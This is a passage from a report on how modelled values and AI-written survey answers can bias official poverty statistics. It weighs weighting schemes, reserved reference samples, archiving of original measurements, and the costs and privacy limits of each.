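A user can keep modelled values out of training only if someone has identified them. In *Changing Data Sources in the Age of Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, De Boom and Reusens (2023), of the statistical office of Flanders in Belgium, advise statistical offices to assume that any derived field in outside data may be a model's prediction. They also warn that if the supplier updates its model without telling anyone, every model that depends on the field can become less reliable.

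Excluding all modelled values has a serious drawback, since some places would then have no labels. Giving the modelled values less weight seems a natural compromise, but it does little about bias. Suppose an office estimates the average poverty rate in the 10,000 villages by pooling 200 measured rates with 9,800 modelled ones that are 4 points too low. These are the average squared errors:

| Method | Average squared error |
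|---|---|
| Pool all villages with equal weight | 15.4 |
| Use the survey alone | 3.1 |
| Pool with the best possible weights | 2.6 |
| Add the measured error to the predictions | 1.1 |

The best possible weights give the modelled values a combined weight of only 16 per cent, and the office would have to know the bias to find those weights. If it has enough measurements to estimate the bias, subtracting the bias would work much better.

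A more practical rule is to allow modelled values in training where no measured values exist, but never in the data used to test or correct the model. A measured test sample can then reveal errors caused by bad training labels.

Offices also need to archive the original measurements, because they can't correct a new model's estimates without them. The main objection is privacy. Johnson and Williams (2026), in *AI Threats to Official Statistics*, warn that AI makes it easier to identify people by combining published datasets. US agencies are responding by publishing less detailed tables and adding noise. Agencies can give approved researchers controlled access to the originals, but many people who train models on official tables would still have only the tables.

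Reserving a reference sample is the most expensive rule to follow. At 20 to 30 households per village, as in the DHS, sampling 200 villages requires 4,000 to 6,000 interviews. Sampling 50 villages would cost about a quarter as much, but the margin of error, about 4 points, would be as large as the error in the example. Meertens and colleagues consider it too expensive to label a new sample by hand every month or quarter. The UN Statistics Division's *SDG monitoring in the AI era* confirms that funding for national statistical systems is also shrinking.

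Setting measured villages aside to correct the estimates leaves fewer for training the model, although an office can recover some of the loss by splitting the villages in several different ways and averaging the results. If the office publishes the measurements, outside researchers can train their own models on them, and the measurements then no longer provide an independent check of those models.

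The cost is easier to justify if many models are corrected with the same sample. Measurements from the same 200 villages could correct every poverty map of the country for that year, as long as none of the models had trained on them.

### AI-written answers in the reference sample

A reference sample of interviews is useful only if real people gave the answers. Johnson and Williams note that people can have a chatbot fill in a survey, to collect a payment or meet a legal duty to respond, and that dishonest interviewers can use AI to invent interviews. They describe these as risks and don't estimate how often either happens.

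AI-written survey answers can be misleading even when they look plausible. OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues that compared them with answers from real people. Of the regression coefficients calculated from the AI-written answers, 48 per cent differed significantly from those calculated from the real answers, and a third of those that differed had the opposite sign. The research newsletter *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026) describes another study in which language models matched the average answers in major household surveys but not how much the answers varied. Such answers would hide the extremes, much as shrinkage does.

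There is little evidence on how often AI completes online surveys. The newsletter's *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026) reports a preprint by researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. They found that AI had probably completed fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses on 12 survey platforms. Prolific has a commercial interest in a low figure, and a well-written AI answer may escape detection. Another issue, *AI and Survey Research* (2026), calls the contamination of online panels one of the most pressing problems in the field and cites a letter in *Nature* about a bot built with an AI reasoning tool.

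If AI-written survey answers resemble what the model already predicts, they weaken the correction in proportion to their share of all answers. In the example with 10,000 villages, the correction would fall from 4 points to 3.96 if AI wrote 1 per cent of the answers, and to 2.8 if it wrote 30 per cent. The survey's margin of error wouldn't reveal that the correction was too small.

The risk is probably greatest for online surveys, which US agencies increasingly use. DHS interviewers visit people at home, so the main danger is that an interviewer invents answers. Supervisors can check for this by revisiting randomly selected households, which makes the sample more expensive.
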